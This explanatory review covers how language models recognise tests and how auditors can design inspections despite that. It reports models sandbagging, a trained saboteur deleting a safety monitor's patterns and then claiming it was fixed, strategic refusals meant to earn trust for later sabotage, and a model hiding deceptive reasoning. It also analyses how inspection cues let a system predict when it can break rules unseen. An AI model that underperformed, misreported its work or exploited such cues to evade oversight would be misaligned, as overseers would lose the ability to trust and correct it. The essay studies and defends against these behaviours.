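Anthropic tried to suppress Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal recognition of tests before releasing it. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that features (patterns in the model's activations) for "fake or suspicious content" and for "rationalism and AI safety" had grown stronger during training. These features were active when the model read staged emails designed to tempt it into blackmail.

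The researchers steered the model away from such features. Hua explains that they also used directions built from pairs of sentences, one introducing a fictional scenario and the other a real one. Mentions of evaluation fell sharply, and in some cases misaligned behaviour increased. According to Hobbhahn, suppressing the feature for fake or suspicious content had both effects, but questions about causation remain. For example, a feature connected with AI safety might also contribute to the model's good behaviour, in which case suppressing it could make behaviour worse directly, whether or not the model recognised a test.

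Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal Through Neuron-Level Intervention*, tested whether recognising a test changes QwQ-32B's behaviour. They looked for the neurons (single units in the network) whose activity differed most between sentences that mentioned a test and other sentences in the same reasoning, then held those neurons at their average level for the other sentences. Mentions of tests almost disappeared, and refusals of harmful requests became less common.

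Refusals fell even on questions where the model had not originally mentioned a test. On one fixed set of these questions, holding 30,000 neurons constant lowered the refusal rate from 56.5% to 46.4%, while doing the same to 30,000 random neurons lowered it to 54.5%.

To separate the causes, the team ran a third version that held the same neurons fixed but left their direct contribution to refusal intact. If A is the refusal rate of the unmodified model, B the rate with the neurons fixed, and C the rate in the third version, then

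B − A = (C − A) + (B − C)

The neurons' direct push towards refusal, measured by B − C, accounted for 48% to 57% of the fall. The team split C − A by whether the model had originally mentioned a test. Answers that originally mentioned one accounted for 4% to 10% of the fall, and the rest accounted for 39% to 47%.

That last share is an upper limit on the effect of recognition in answers that never mentioned a test, since other internal changes may have contributed to it. The 4% to 10% is small partly because only answers that mentioned a test could count towards it. The decomposition covers one model and one benchmark, but it shows that steering can overstate the effect of recognition, perhaps by half, because recognition and refusal share some neurons.

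### When recognition makes a model less careful

Recognising a test can make models behave better, but Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), in *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, found that it can also make them behave worse. They built a probe for test-related reasoning in three models and used it to edit each model's weights, making such reasoning more or less likely.

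They then gave the models 150 pairs of harmful tasks. In one pair, the task was to forge an academic transcript with a document generator, for Stanford University in one version and for "Test University" in the other. A program counted the model as complying if it used the tool. The table gives percentages, and its two columns on reasoning come from a separate set of harmful prompts.

| Model and edit | Reasoning mentions being evaluated | Reasoning treats the scenario as unreal | Complies, real name | Complies, invented name |
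| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| QwQ-32B, unedited | 17.7 | 32.0 | 36.2 | 69.7 |
| QwQ-32B, away | 0.8 | 7.3 | 28.8 | 53.0 |
| QwQ-32B, towards | 57.9 | 71.2 | 56.3 | 85.2 |
| Qwen3-32B, unedited | 22.9 | 31.0 | 20.1 | 37.5 |
| Qwen3-32B, away | 6.2 | 23.1 | 41.8 | 68.0 |
| Qwen3-32B, towards | 44.7 | 42.4 | 22.2 | 42.2 |
| Distill-Qwen-32B, unedited | 11.7 | 21.5 | 12.0 | 20.8 |
| Distill-Qwen-32B, away | 0.9 | 10.0 | 9.4 | 15.4 |
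| Distill-Qwen-32B, towards | 27.9 | 55.4 | 27.5 | 40.2 |

QwQ and Distill-Qwen complied more when pushed towards test-related reasoning and less when pushed away from it. A test that these models recognised would therefore make them look more dangerous than they are. Qwen3 complied about as much as before when pushed towards such reasoning, but roughly twice as much when pushed away from it.

The columns on reasoning show that the edits towards test-related reasoning also made QwQ and Distill-Qwen, the two models whose compliance rose, much more likely to treat the scenario as unreal, by 39 and 34 points. For Qwen3 the increase was only 11 points. Editing Qwen3 away from such reasoning removed most of its talk of evaluation but left most of its talk of unreal scenarios. One explanation may be that models are more careful when they suspect they are being graded and less careful when they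 believe the scenario is unreal. With only three models, this is just a hypothesis.

Damage from the edits could also explain part of the Qwen3 result. The edits away from test-related reasoning could be up to five times as strong as the edits towards it, and compliance rose with both. Feng and colleagues guarded against this by holding random neurons at fixed values for comparison and checking that general ability had not changed.

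Even without editing, all three models complied far more often when the university was invented. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found a similar asymmetry. When harmful requests were framed as hypothetical, models switched from refusing to complying about twice as often as they switched the other way. Signs of evaluation awareness in their reasoning also became about twice as common, while the same framing made almost no difference on harmless requests.

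### Evidence of small effects

Other research finds that recognising a test has little effect on behaviour. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026) found only small causal effects in open-weight reasoning models. Abdelnabi and Salem themselves saw no significant change in compliance on two other sets of harmful requests, including HarmBench, even though the same edits greatly changed how often the models mentioned tests. They suggest that their judge may have struggled with long answers that complied in part, but a small or absent effect would also explain the result.

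*Propensity Inference* (2026) varied many details of test scenarios and measured how each one affected unsanctioned behaviour. One was a tag, common in published alignment tests, that tells the model to reason in a scratchpad. Some researchers suspect that models have learned to treat this tag as a sign of a test. The tag affected the behaviour of the most capable quarter of the models, but only slightly. Whether the model's actions could have any consequences also made little difference. However, some models may have missed this detail, because the scenarios conveyed it fairly subtly, while threats and conflicting goals often took up several paragraphs.

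Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5, one of its newer models, says the model can largely distinguish tests from real use internally, but reports "only modest behavioral effects" so far. Anthropic also made the scenarios in Petri, its automated auditing tool, more realistic, which should have increased misbehaviour if recognising tests had been suppressing it. The rate of misbehaviour stayed broadly similar for most models, and several models took less initiative than before.

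Anthropic's explanation for that decrease limits what the experiment can show. The realistic versions placed the honeypots, or staged opportunities to misbehave, later in the scenario and surrounded them with routine material. Some models missed them, which could have offset an increase in misbehaviour among the models that noticed them.

The evidence on Sonnet 4.5 is mixed. Apollo Research tested the model and could not rule out that its low rates of deception were "at least partially driven by its evaluation awareness", as Fortune (2025) reported. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Claude Sonnet 4.5* that recognition cannot be the main reason for the improved results, because the model also did better in situations that could easily have come up in real use, where it could not have known it was being tested. This is a good argument against recognition explaining all of the improvement, though Mowshowitz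 accepts that recognition had some effect in many places.

### Why the results differ

Differences between models explain only part of the conflict, because three of the studies used QwQ-32B and still disagreed. Fan and colleagues made the model much safer by inserting a statement about evaluation. Feng and colleagues made it refuse less by suppressing neurons linked to evaluation, which is consistent with that result. Abdelnabi and Salem, however, made it comply more by pushing it towards test-related reasoning.

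The tasks differed and may have suggested different kinds of test. A request for bomb-making instructions looks like a safety test, which a model passes by refusing, while a request to fill in a form for "Test University" looks more like a test of tool use, which it passes by complying. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* found this distinction in the reasoning of Qwen3-32B. The model complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it treated a prompt as a test of its ability to follow instructions than when it treated the prompt as a test of its limits. Studies that count both as "evaluation awareness" average two effects that can cancel out.

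The size of an effect also depends on how the researchers produced it. Fan and colleagues put an explicit statement about being tested in every chain of thought, whereas many models mention a test in only a few percent of runs. If a model recognised 2% of its tests, an effect of 33 points in each recognised run would change the average score by less than one point. The average would change more if the model recognised more of its tests.

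Instructions also affect whether models show awareness of being tested. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found almost no open talk of evaluation in most of the open-weight models it studied. Removing instructions that told models to reflect on their own thinking eliminated awareness even in capable models. Experiments that include such instructions may therefore find effects that would not appear in a product without them.

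These differences could explain most of the conflict, though nobody seems to have varied the model, task and method within one experiment. Nearly all the studies measure misconduct or responses to harmful requests, so the bank's auditor can learn little from them about whether recognising a test would change how a model treats two loan applicants with different names.

### Four explanations

Researchers disagree about why a model would behave differently in a test. Auditors need to know the reason because it determines what the model is likely to do when it does not recognise a test.

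In **strategic concealment**, the model has aims that its developers would not accept and behaves well while they might be watching. Apollo Research (2026) warns that a system capable of both deception and evaluation awareness could appear benign in tests and act differently once deployed. *A Framework for Eval Awareness* points out that the model must recognise real deployment as well as tests, and must judge how reliably it does both, because a model that suspected every situation was a test would have to behave well all the time.

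According to the framework, evaluation awareness mostly does not matter in models that reason poorly about strategy, as many current models do. That may be true of the danger that a model has a hidden plan, but it is not true of test scores, because the calculation that gave 3.1% gives the same result whether the model is scheming or merely reacting to a familiar format.

A model may have learned to be cautious because training rewarded refusals on suspicious-looking prompts, which would not require any hidden aim. The neurons that Feng and colleagues found fit this explanation. Anthropic gives a similar account of Sonnet 4.5, quoted in Futurism's *Out of Alignment*. The company expects refusals based on suspicion of a trick to be rare in deployment, but considers refusing safer than playing along if a real situation ever seems outlandish to the model.

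The model may be role-playing, treating the scenario as a story and continuing it in the expected way. A dramatic set-up about an AI facing shutdown might then produce dramatic misconduct. *Propensity Inference* offers some support for this explanation. It interprets its results as evidence that prominent elements of the narrative influence models more than the consequences of their actions do.

A model might reasonably agree to forge a transcript for a university that does not exist, because doing so harms nobody. This fits the high rates of compliance when the names are invented. It fits less well with *Propensity Inference*, where consequences had a weak effect, unless the models overlooked those consequences.

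Researchers could distinguish these explanations by varying two things separately: whether the model's actions have real effects, and whether anyone will review them.

| Explanation | Real effects, no review | No real effects, reviewed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strategic concealment | Misbehaves if it stands to gain | Behaves well |
| Habit of caution | Careful only if the task resembles tests from training | Careful only if the task resembles tests from training |
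| Role-play | Follows the story | Follows the story |
| Nothing real at stake | Behaves well | Complies more readily |

A habit of caution should also weaken when researchers reword a familiar test without changing its meaning. A model that is role-playing should behave differently when they alter the plot but keep the same opportunity to misbehave. To identify concealment, they would also have to vary what the model stands to gain. All these experiments depend on the model believing what it reads about its situation, and a model that distrusts the claim "nobody will review this" may behave as if somebody will. More than one explanation may be true of the same model. In an example from Abdelnabi and Salem, the model considered in a single piece of reasoning both that the user might want to see a refusal and that the user might want a realistic fake document.

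The explanations imply different behaviour by the loan assistant. Suppose caution makes the model recommend further investigation for any application that looks invented. Both applications in each of the auditor's pairs would get that recommendation, so the auditor would find equal treatment even if the model favoured some names when approving or refusing genuine applications. If the model instead treated the invented applicants as unreal and approved them all, the pairs would also match, and the result would be just as uninformative.

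### Sandbagging

A model that recognises a test of ability may also deliberately underperform, or sandbag, which makes it look less capable than it is. This matters most when a developer tests for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems, and relaxes its safeguards if the model does badly.

Suppose a model recognises 30% of its test runs and solves 40% of the problems in those, but 70% in the rest. Its overall score is 0.3 × 40% + 0.7 × 70% = 61%, nine points below its ability of 70%. If it recognised every run, it would score 40%.

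Fan and colleagues note that a model cannot use this kind of adaptation to exceed its real ability. A high score is therefore reasonable evidence that the model can do the task, provided it had not seen the answers in training, but a low score is weaker evidence that it cannot.

*Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (Meinke, Schoen and colleagues, 2024) showed that models can sandbag without being trained to. The researchers gave models multiplication problems and a document describing what would happen afterwards. In one version, a score above 50% would lead the developers to remove the model's arithmetic ability. In the other, a low score would. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 34% of the problems right in the first version and 99% in the second. Because the researchers supplied the incentive and placed it where the model would read it, the result shows that the model could sandbag,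 but not how often models do so in ordinary tests.

A model may score low for reasons other than secret underperformance, including unclear instructions, a faulty scoring program and open refusal. Comparing versions of a test that differ only in the stated consequences of a good score, as Meinke and colleagues did, rules out most of these. But the comparison works only if the tester can guess which consequences affect the model's behaviour.

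Further training is another way to check whether a model is underperforming on purpose, or sandbagging. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues had one team prepare five models, some of which sandbagged. A second team tried to identify the sandbagging models but could not do so reliably. Training on a single correct demonstration restored those models to full performance, but it sometimes raised the other models' scores too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

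## Designing inspections for systems that may recognise them

The bank's auditor cannot assume that the loan assistant treats 500 invented applications like real ones. The auditor can make the invented applications harder to recognise, or vary the inspections so that the model can never reliably predict that a decision will go unchecked. The auditor can also examine the model's reasoning and activations, not just its recommendations.

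### Copying real working conditions

In Petri, Anthropic's auditing tool, a language model acts as the auditor, inventing a scenario, playing the user and making up the results of the tested model's tool calls. Invented details can reveal that the scenario is a test, so Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and program code to copy from.

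The team then showed a judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, pairs of transcripts, one from an audit and one from real use of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. In the audits, a user asked a model to repair a program without changing its tests, one of which included a requirement that no repair could meet. The realism win rate is the share of pairs in which the judge mistook the audit for the real transcript, so random guessing would give about 50%. The real material raised the win rate from 4.6% to 32.8%.

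The judge still picked out the audit in two pairs out of three. However, it saw both transcripts side by side, which is probably easier than recognising a test while taking part in it. The real transcripts came from 25 sessions of one researcher's work, and a different set might give a different rate.

The added realism made no significant difference to how often Sonnet 4.5 cheated by changing the tests. An older model, Sonnet 3.7, cheated slightly more often in the realistic audits, but the margins of error were wide. Kissane and colleagues caution that some models might change their behaviour only when they are almost certain which situation they are in.

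Real material helps less when the request itself is suspicious. In another scenario, a model could prevent its own shutdown after learning that a newer version was about to replace it. Even with real material, the win rate was close to zero. Rewriting the scenario raised the rate to 15%, and adding real material to the rewritten version raised it only to 19.3%.

In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) call this task-driven awareness, to distinguish it from awareness caused by an unconvincing environment. They built a close imitation of Claude Code and ran ordinary programming tasks in it. Most of the models they tested did worse than chance at telling these sessions from real ones, and the best was right 62% of the time. When the task offered an opportunity to sabotage safety research, all of them judged the audits more test-like than real sessions.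 Auditors may be unable to prevent this, because models probably don't yet do such high-stakes work outside tests. The bank's auditor has an easier job, because the assistant assesses loan applications every day.

### Newer models and more elaborate audits

*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) tested two further methods on newer models. In critique refinement, the auditor writes several drafts of each message or tool result. A second copy of the tested model criticises the drafts, the auditor revises them, and the copy chooses the one that looks most like real use. The other method, DISH, runs the tested model inside a programming agent's actual software instead of an imitation. The table gives realism win rates, with each model judging its own audits.

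| Model | General audits: Petri | General audits: with critique refinement | Programming audits: Petri | Programming audits: with DISH |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | 9% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | 2% | 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | 0.1% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | 1% | 3% |

Both methods helped, but Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 still recognised more than nine audits in ten. Only the DISH results for Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 were statistically significant.

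Critique refinement also made audits stray from their purpose. A request that would expose misconduct often looks suspicious, and making it less suspicious can remove what the auditor wanted to test. The score for how closely GPT-5.5's audits followed their instructions fell from 0.88 to 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1. Realism still improved in the audits that stayed close to their instructions.

Realistic audits also exposed different faults. Sonnet 4.6 more often complied with harmful requests placed inside routine work. GPT-5.5 scored better, largely because realistic audits no longer put it in the extreme situations where it had taken drastic, unrequested steps such as emailing a regulator. When the team instead used a similar amount of computing to run more attempts per audit, it found worse behaviour in less realistic conversations. An auditor looking for the worst a model might do could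 reasonably prefer the extra attempts, but one estimating its ordinary conduct needs realistic audits.

The tested model also gains some influence over its own audit, because copies of it criticise and choose the auditor's drafts. Ahlqvist and colleagues saw no sign of a model exploiting this, but did not investigate the possibility.

Petri's auditor can normally go back and try a different approach when a model mentions a test. Souly and colleagues warn that this may produce a conversation in which the model still suspects a test but the auditor has not detected this. An audit report should therefore count the abandoned attempts too.

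### Replaying real conversations

An auditor can start from a real scenario instead of inventing one. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. To forecast how a new model would behave, they cut off conversations with its predecessor after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. Another model graded the replies for 20 kinds of misconduct.

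Replayed conversations are much harder to recognise as tests than ordinary tests are. GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations as tests when asked directly, and at least 98.9% of the transcripts in every group of ordinary tests. Its rate for replayed conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of its rate for real ones.

When the rate of a kind of misconduct rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 after a release, the replay predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. For GPT-5.4, however, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same. The worst error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues blame most of the large errors on differences between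 the replay software and the live service, which they may be able to fix.

A replay can also miss rare failures. By the spot-check formula, a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million.

Agents are harder to replay than chatbots, because their tools depend on files and services that have since changed. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. The team therefore had another model simulate the tools, with access to the original transcript, a copy of the code from that time, past tool results and read-only network services. With all of these, a judge picked the simulated version as the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing, compared with 11.6% without them.

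### The privacy cost of replays

Replaying conversations puts what people wrote to a new use. OpenAI took ChatGPT conversations only from users who let it use their data to improve its models. It excluded temporary chats and conversations with attached files, removed identifying details automatically and published only aggregate figures. It also excluded business accounts and traffic from companies that build their own products on its models. These exclusions protect customers, but as a result the forecasts cover products such as the loan assistant least well.

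Outside auditors do not have this data. Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. These forecasts were wrong by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on OpenAI's recent data. That is accurate enough to suggest which problems are common, but outsiders still cannot check OpenAI's own figures.

The bank's auditor could take genuine applications from last year, change only the name and submit both versions. The auditor would have to change the name everywhere, since a payslip or email address with the old name would be an obvious sign of a test. Applicants supplied their details to get a loan, so the bank would also need a legal basis for using those details in a test. Removing personal details would not fully solve this, because an applicant's income, employer and district can identify them,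 and the assistant needs that information to make its recommendation.

### What tests show about a system that adapts

Even realistic tests may contain clues that a capable model can recognise. In *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) use game theory to work out what testing can establish in that case. It is a position paper and reports no experiments.

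In their main example, a company gives a programming assistant 1,000 tests and, if it passes them all, uses it 10,000 times. The company thinks there is a 50% chance that the assistant is misaligned and prefers to write code with security flaws. Suppose first that a misaligned assistant would do this at random in 1% of tasks. Its chance of passing every test would be 0.99^1,000, or about 0.004%. Passing them all would therefore reduce the odds that the assistant is misaligned to less than 1 in 20,000.

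This reasoning fails if the assistant adapts to the tests. If it recognises every one, it can write secure code in all of them and flawed code afterwards, so a clean record says nothing about its intentions. If it can never tell a test from real use, it has to behave the same way in both. Let p be the probability that it writes flawed code in any one task. The expected number of flaws in real use is

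(1 − p)^1,000 × 10,000 × p

where the first term is the chance of passing every test. The whole expression is largest when p is 1/1,001. Even an assistant that chose p to do the most damage would fail the tests 63% of the time, and if it passed, it would write about 10 flawed programs out of 10,000. Tests that look exactly like real use can therefore both catch a misaligned system and limit the harm it does if it gets through.

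Running more tests would not help if real use sometimes contains a sign that never appears in tests, because a system that misbehaves only when it sees that sign would pass them all. The company would have to find and remove the sign, or add it to the tests.

All these results assume that the company notices every flaw in the tests. If some flaws look like honest mistakes or go unnoticed, a clean record is weaker evidence.

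### An inspection game

Inspections can continue after release, and a simple game shows how often they need to happen. Suppose that breaking a rule in one case gains a system 1 if nobody inspects the case and costs it 9 if somebody does. If q is the chance of inspection, the expected gain is

(1 − q) × 1 − q × 9 = 1 − 10q

This is positive only if q is below 10%. A developer that inspects 20% of cases at random would seem to have a comfortable margin.

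But the system may be able to estimate its chance of being inspected more accurately than by assuming 20% if some cue, such as an unusual file name, appears more often in inspected cases than in ordinary ones. The next table shows an example with 1,000 cases, of which the developer inspects 200.

| | Cue in 90% of inspections and 5% of ordinary cases | Cue in 50% of inspections and 40% of ordinary cases |
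| --- | --- | --- |
| Inspections with the cue | 180 | 100 |
| Inspections without the cue | 20 | 100 |
| Ordinary cases with the cue | 40 | 320 |
| Ordinary cases without the cue | 760 | 480 |
| Chance of inspection if the cue is absent | 20 / 780 = 2.6% | 100 / 580 = 17% |

When the strong cue is absent, the chance of inspection falls to 2.6%, so the system benefits from breaking the rule. The absence of the weak cue still leaves a 17% chance, which is high enough that breaking the rule has no net benefit.

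The developer could respond to the strong cue by inspecting more cases, but would have to inspect more than 51% of them to bring the chance back above 10%. Removing the cue from inspections or adding it to ordinary cases would usually take less effort. If 90% of ordinary cases also had the cue, the system could infer nothing from its absence, and the chance would return to 20%.

The inspections also have to detect violations reliably. If an inspector notices only half of them, a 17% chance of inspection becomes an 8.6% chance of being caught, and breaking the rule is worthwhile again.

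More generally, if a violation gains g when unseen and costs c when seen, it pays whenever the chance of being caught is below

g / (g + c)

With a gain of 9 and a loss of 1, the threshold is 90%. Random inspection therefore works best for small, repeated decisions such as loan recommendations. It offers little protection against a single act with a very large gain, which a developer would need to prevent by other means, such as requiring a person's approval.

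As with spot checks on the developer's server, the bank can avoid cues entirely by letting the auditor draw real files at random from the log after the assistant has made its recommendations. But any unfair refusal in the sample has already affected a real person. The log also contains no pairs of applicants who differ only in name, so the auditor would still need replays to test whether names affect the recommendations.

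### When a system might weigh the odds

The payoffs of 1 and 9 are invented, and nobody can look up a real model's payoffs. The game applies only if the system behaves as if it had payoffs.

An AI system's behaviour can change with what it stands to gain or lose. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's arithmetic scores changed when a document described the consequences of a high score. Kovařík and colleagues reproduce a similar case, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet planned to give wrong answers in a biology test because a high score would prevent its deployment. It then reconsidered, partly because it suspected that the test was about ethics, and submitted the correct answers.

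Another reason is selection, which requires no planning. Some weeds have evolved to look like crops because farmers pulled up the ones that did not. Similarly, a developer that tests many versions of a model, retrains the ones that fail and keeps the ones that pass could end up with a model that misbehaves only in situations the tests do not cover. Kovařík and colleagues therefore want testers to assume strategic behaviour unless there is compelling evidence both that the system lacks the necessary abilities and that nothing is selecting for such behaviour.

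That seems a sensible default where the possible harm is serious, but it is less convincing as a description of how current models work. *Propensity Inference*, for example, found that consequences had little effect on misconduct. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes models that are merely fragile, reacting to incidental features of a test, from models that respond to a test in order to pursue different aims elsewhere. The two kinds of model can behave identically during the test.

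An experimenter could try to find out whether a model is weighing the odds of being inspected or reacting to a familiar format by telling it different inspection rates, such as 1% and 50%. Provided the model believes these rates, it should break rules more often at the lower one if it is weighing the odds, but not if it is reacting to the format.

Random inspection does not deter a model that ignores the odds of being inspected, but it still gives the auditor a representative sample of what the model does.

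### Finding a planted objective

An auditor can also look for evidence that a model's behaviour does not reveal. Researchers test how well this works by planting a fault in a model and asking people who don't know what the fault is to find it.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to write whatever a reward model would score highly. A reward model is a program that grades answers during training, and this one supposedly gave higher scores to odd features, such as chocolate in recipes. The researchers also trained the model not to reveal its objective. Four teams then investigated it. The three with access to the weights and training data found the objective, using methods that included searching the data and analysing activations. The fourth, which could only send queries, did not find it.

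This supports the case for giving auditors deeper access, but the exercise was small. One team had neither the weights nor the training data, and the others had both, so the result does not show which mattered more. An outside auditor would also find it harder to search a commercial model's training data, because there is far more of it and developers seldom share it.

### Three saboteurs and two harmless models

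Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested the audit that Anthropic runs before it releases a model. They trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at Anthropic and prepared two harmless versions for comparison. One saboteur, when asked to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing, deleted the monitor's lists of search patterns, then reported that the monitor was fixed.

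An automated auditor based on Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts, with scores and a summary report for each model. A researcher then had two hours to identify the saboteurs, a job he also does in Anthropic's real audits. He classified all five models correctly, putting the probability of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each harmless model.

The automated auditor's scores and reports alone revealed only one of the three saboteurs. The auditor had flagged the other two's misconduct in individual transcripts, but these warnings disappeared when it combined the results. If 1,990 transcripts score 3 out of 10 for misconduct and ten score 10, the average is still only 3.04. The researcher found the evidence by reading the transcripts with the highest scores. An audit report should therefore describe the worst cases as well as the averages.

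The harmless versions also misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models do, which made the saboteurs harder to pick out. All three saboteurs would have scored visibly worse than the released Sonnet 4.5.

In one transcript, a saboteur correctly refused an unauthorised order to make another AI model available outside the company. Part of its private reasoning was that, if this was a test, refusing might build trust and give it more freedom for sabotage later. An auditor who looked only at the refusal would have counted it as good behaviour.

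This was an easy test in other respects. Nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide their aims from auditors or to behave well whenever they recognised an audit, and all three sometimes committed obvious sabotage. Treutlein and colleagues expect that a model that did only slightly poor work would be much harder to catch, because each fault could pass for an honest mistake.

Automated auditors may also share blind spots with the models they examine. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* objects that most of the models Anthropic used to evaluate Opus 4.8 came from the same family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. Using both a judge from another developer and human readers would reduce this risk.

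### Suppressing recognition during a test

An auditor with access to a model's activations can also steer them to try to suppress the model's recognition of a test during the test. Anthropic did this with Sonnet 4.5 and later models. The Opus 4.6 system card, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, reported "modest increases" in some kinds of misaligned behaviour under steering. For Claude Mythos Preview, an outsider's summary in *Evaluation Awareness* reports that steering made the model more willing to help with misuse but had limited effects on deception and power-seeking. The summary also found that the steered model misbehaved less than Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did without steering.

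If these results are accurate, recognition was hiding some misconduct in these models, though probably not much. But the auditor altered the model's activations to test it, and customers don't receive answers from a model altered in this way. It may therefore no longer be the model under audit, even if its weights are the same and their hash matches.

The result of a steered test is best treated as an estimate of what the original model would do if it did not recognise the test. The estimate is accurate only if steering removes recognition and changes nothing else, but in Feng and colleagues' study of QwQ-32B, recognition and refusal shared some neurons. Strong steering can also break a model. When Heidari and colleagues steered Qwen3-32B, it returned empty answers at some strengths and layers.

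An auditor can check for these side effects with the controls Feng and colleagues used: random changes of the same size and tests of general ability. Two further checks would help.

- Try several strengths. A gradual change over a moderate range is more convincing than a sudden one at the strength where the model starts to break.
- Look for a realistic test in which the unsteered model misbehaves in the same way. If there is one, the finding no longer depends on steering.

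Good behaviour under steering is also hard to interpret, because the steering may have stopped the model from mentioning tests without stopping it from recognising them. The auditor should therefore report the results with and without steering separately. For the bank, the unsteered result describes the assistant its customers use, and the steered result indicates how far to trust the unsteered one.

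### Deception and trust

Realistic tests and hidden inspections mislead the system under test, and some people object that this could damage trust on both sides.

A model that has been tested on many staged emergencies may mistake a real one for a test. Models already make this kind of mistake. When Kissane and colleagues had Sonnet 4.5 compare real conversations with one another, it rated those with harmful requests as the least realistic. Sonnet 4.5 and a smaller model, Haiku 4.5, also mentioned being tested in about 1% of their answers to such requests. The team did not investigate whether earlier tests had caused this suspicion. Still, a model that treats a real person's crisis as an exercise could do harm, especially if it is less careful when it thinks nothing is at stake.

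Lying directly to a model may also achieve little. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), models whose instructions said they were in deployment still estimated a 15% to 55% chance that they were being evaluated. If developers often make this claim falsely, models may learn to ignore it, which would make it harder for developers to tell a model something true about its situation.

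People may reasonably object if companies run secret tests on their conversations or if auditors deceive bank staff. Much of this deception is unnecessary. In the inspection game, the developer can publish the inspection rate, because the deterrent is that the system cannot predict which cases the inspector will choose. The bank could likewise announce that an auditor reviews one application in five and sometimes submits test cases, without identifying them. Reviewing past decisions deceives nobody, although the auditor still reads applicants' files. Staged scenarios are easier to justify for serious risks that an auditor cannot safely study in real use, and the auditor can publish the scenarios after the audit.

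### Training for the same conduct

A developer could instead train a model to behave the same way whether or not it thinks anyone is watching. Anthropic already asks this of Claude in Claude's constitution, which describes how the company wants its models to behave.

One way to train for it is to give the model each task twice, once with a sign of a test and once without, and to penalise any difference in its behaviour:

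total loss = ordinary loss + λ × D(P(a | x), P(a | x′))

Here x is the task, x′ is the same task with the sign added, and P gives the probability of each possible action a. D measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are, and λ controls how much the difference counts. If this works, the model may still recognise a test, but recognising it no longer changes its behaviour. The auditor would then have much less need to disguise tests.

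There is some evidence that the general method works. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) trained models to respond to a prompt the same way with and without added text, such as a hint at the user's opinion or an attempt to get round the model's rules. This made the models less likely to flatter users or give in to such attempts. The added text did not include signs of a test, so the evidence is indirect.

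A model can be consistent and still unsafe, for example if it always favours certain names. The training may also not carry over to signs the developer did not think of. Since all training takes place under the developer's control, a model might learn to be consistent only in situations that resemble training.

The developer must also be careful about what it penalises. Kovařík and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI penalised a model for deceptive reasoning, and the model learned to hide the reasoning while continuing to misbehave. Penalising a model for mentioning tests could have a similar effect, leaving it just as sensitive to tests but harder to monitor. It is safer to penalise differences in what the model does and leave its reasoning alone.

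To check whether the training worked, the auditor needs signs of a test that the developer did not use in training. For the loan assistant, the developer could give the auditor a list of the signs it used, and the auditor could add different ones to copies of genuine applications. If the recommendations changed, the auditor would know that the training had not carried over to the new signs and that the assistant's results in recognisable tests were still unreliable.
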